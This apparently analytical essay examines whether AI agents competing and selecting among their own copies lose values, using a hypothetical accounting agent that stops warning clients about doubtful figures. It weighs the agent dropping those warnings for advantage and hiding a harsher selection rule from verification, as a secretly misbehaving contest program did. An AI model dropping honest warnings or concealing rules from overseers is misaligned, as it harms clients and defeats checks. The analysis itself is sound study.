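### When only a single decision-maker would be enough

Bostrom's conclusion is conditional. If competition by default eliminates what we value, he argues, the only way to avoid long-term disaster is to control evolution through a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. He sees no strong reason either to accept or to reject that condition. The argument proceeds by elimination:

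1. Agents could try to stop growth-maximising types from arising. But such types can emerge unpredictably from learning and enhancement, and some of the people alive today would probably choose to become them.
2. The alternative is to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing the growth-maximising types and subsidising the others.
3. A local power that does this reduces its own productivity. Selection then resumes among the powers themselves and favours those that maximise production.
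4. A singleton has no outside competitors, so selection has no higher level at which to resume.

The accounting agent is a local power because it controls which of its variants survive but not which bookkeepers clients hire. The third step fails if the protected trait also makes the agent more productive. Slack does this when it lets an unfinished improvement survive.

A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a widely shared moral code that enforces itself. Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should try to create one now, because it might become oppressive and permanent.

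Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, identifies more possible ways to avoid this pressure. A world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders could stop competition from taking the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example of such competition is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per unit of land, and the larger groups tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers on some remote islands kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them by sea.

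The third possibility matters for an agent that wants slack, because with a good enough defence it can survive even as its share shrinks. An accounting agent with its own hardware, a secure power supply and clients on permanent contracts could select among its copies as gently as it liked.

Suppose competition is sure to decide the future if all three safeguards are missing. The probability that it does so is then at least the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination given no world government, and that there is no strong defence given neither. Assadi doesn't propose values for these. If each safeguard has a 70% chance of being in place when the previous ones are absent, the risk is at least 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%.

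### What rivals could agree on

Coordination works only if the rivals want it. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) separates two problems that people often confuse. In an arms race, every party would prefer smaller arsenals, so all of them gain from an agreement that holds. But an agent that wants growth for its own sake gains nothing from slowing down. If the accounting agent's rival also regrets the loss of its warnings, the two could agree to reject variants that fail a warning test. If the rival cares only about growing, the accounting agent has to pay it, constrain it or defend itself.

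Even rivals willing to make an agreement have to check that the others comply. Assadi mentions proposals for putting large sums in escrow, which anyone who broke an agreement would forfeit, but somebody must still detect the breach. He also describes a contest in which programmers write code that looks harmless to expert judges but secretly misbehaves. The 2015 task was to write a program for verifying nuclear disarmament, and the winning entry could be made to accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. An agent that promised to select gently could hide a harsher rule in the same way.

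Coordination is easier when the parties give up little through restraint, because each then gains less by cheating. They may give up very little, since the instructions needed to value something probably take up a tiny fraction of the resources that intelligence requires. The accounting agent's rule about doubtful figures might fill one page. Following the rule takes more resources than storing it, so this reply works best for values that an agent can keep without acting on them all the time.

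A small advantage also gives regulators time to react. Suppose a type of agent that ignores warnings multiplies 1% faster per round than the others, and regulators notice it when it makes up 1% of the population. It would take about 460 more rounds to reach half the population. If it doubled relative to the others every round, it would take fewer than seven. In the first case, regulators could therefore tolerate a few violators and suppress them later, much as most laws keep crime at an acceptable level without eliminating it.

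But even a tiny disadvantage matters over enough rounds of reproduction. An agent that falls behind its rival by 0.01% per round has 99% of the rival's resources after 100 rounds, 37% after 10,000 and less than 0.01% after 100,000. A small disadvantage gives agents more time to reach an agreement, but they still need one.

### Competing now and acting on values later

An agent might avoid a competitive disadvantage by waiting to act on a value. The accounting agent could stop warning clients, select among its copies as hard as its rival does, and resume the warnings once it is secure. Carlsmith discusses the general idea as the "strategy-stealing assumption", which is roughly that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever their competitors do.

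Paul Christiano makes a hopeful argument of this kind in an essay quoted in *Are selection forces selecting for or against altruism?* He writes that "what natural selection selects for is patience." If selection is efficient, he expects the most influential people in a thousand years to be those who care today about what happens then. An agent that postpones its warnings for the sake of later clients is patient in this sense.

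An agent that selects among its own variants takes a risk if it postpones the warnings, because the test does not measure the intention to resume them. Hundreds of rounds of selection for bookkeeping could remove that intention. The agent would have to keep it outside the line of variants, perhaps in a stored copy of the founder with authority to take over on a fixed date, and later versions would have to honour that arrangement.

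Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. Some rivals don't mind if their successors have different values, so they save the resources a careful agent uses to prevent drift. Others may win because they are less cautious, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. He acknowledges that he picked the most troublesome of all possible rivals, and that real competition may never produce them.

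### Losses that no rival forced

The growth calculations assumed that resources change hands after every internal round, but outside competition can be much slower. Suppose the accounting agent completes a round every hour and clients choose their bookkeeper once a year. In the earlier example, 100 rounds cut the warning rate from 90% to about 66%. Those rounds would take about four days, so the rate would fall that far before any client had a chance to leave.

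The rival can run rounds just as quickly, so the agent can't ignore it until the end of the year. But if improvements run out as in the earlier calculation, the rival closes 99% of its original gap in 44 rounds, or less than two days, and the gentler agent does so in 90 rounds, or less than four days. By the time clients compare the two, gentler selection makes almost no difference, and the only disadvantage left is from the warnings themselves.

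If the agent continues for the rest of the year, it runs about 8,700 more rounds with almost nothing to gain. Suppose warnings don't affect the score, and the log odds of a warning change at random by 0.1 per round. Over the whole year, the log odds have a standard deviation of about 9.4, and the chance that the agent will end up reporting less than 10% of doubtful figures is nearly one in three. If it had stopped after 90 rounds, the chance would have been a few in a million. These estimates assume that the random changes stay the same size all year, but much smaller changes could still do serious damage.

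When outside competition does not force the loss of a value, an agent can prevent that loss by itself. It can stop selecting among its copies when the gains run out, use a gentler selection rule, or compare the current version with the founder. Under competitive pressure, an agent that keeps the value may lose the resources it needs to act on it. The remedy must then change the terms of competition through an agreement, an authority that binds the rivals, a strong defence, or clients who pay for the value.

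The agent could test which kind of loss it faces by letting a variant that still warns clients serve some of them for a year. If this variant keeps its clients and covers its costs, competition did not force the agent to drop the warnings that year. A short trial would probably miss a small disadvantage that compounds over decades, so the agent should also measure how much of its earnings the warnings use up.

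The agent could also give up a value because it expects competitive pressure. Bostrom points out that those who foresee being outcompeted may cut back on what they value before anyone overtakes them. They may gain some time this way if the forecast is right, but if it is wrong, they have caused the loss themselves.

One agent's careless selection can also put pressure on another. If the rival accidentally drops its warnings and this lowers its fees, the accounting agent has to compete with those fees. An agreement might still help, because the rival may want its warnings back once it notices they are gone, unless its later versions have stopped caring about them.
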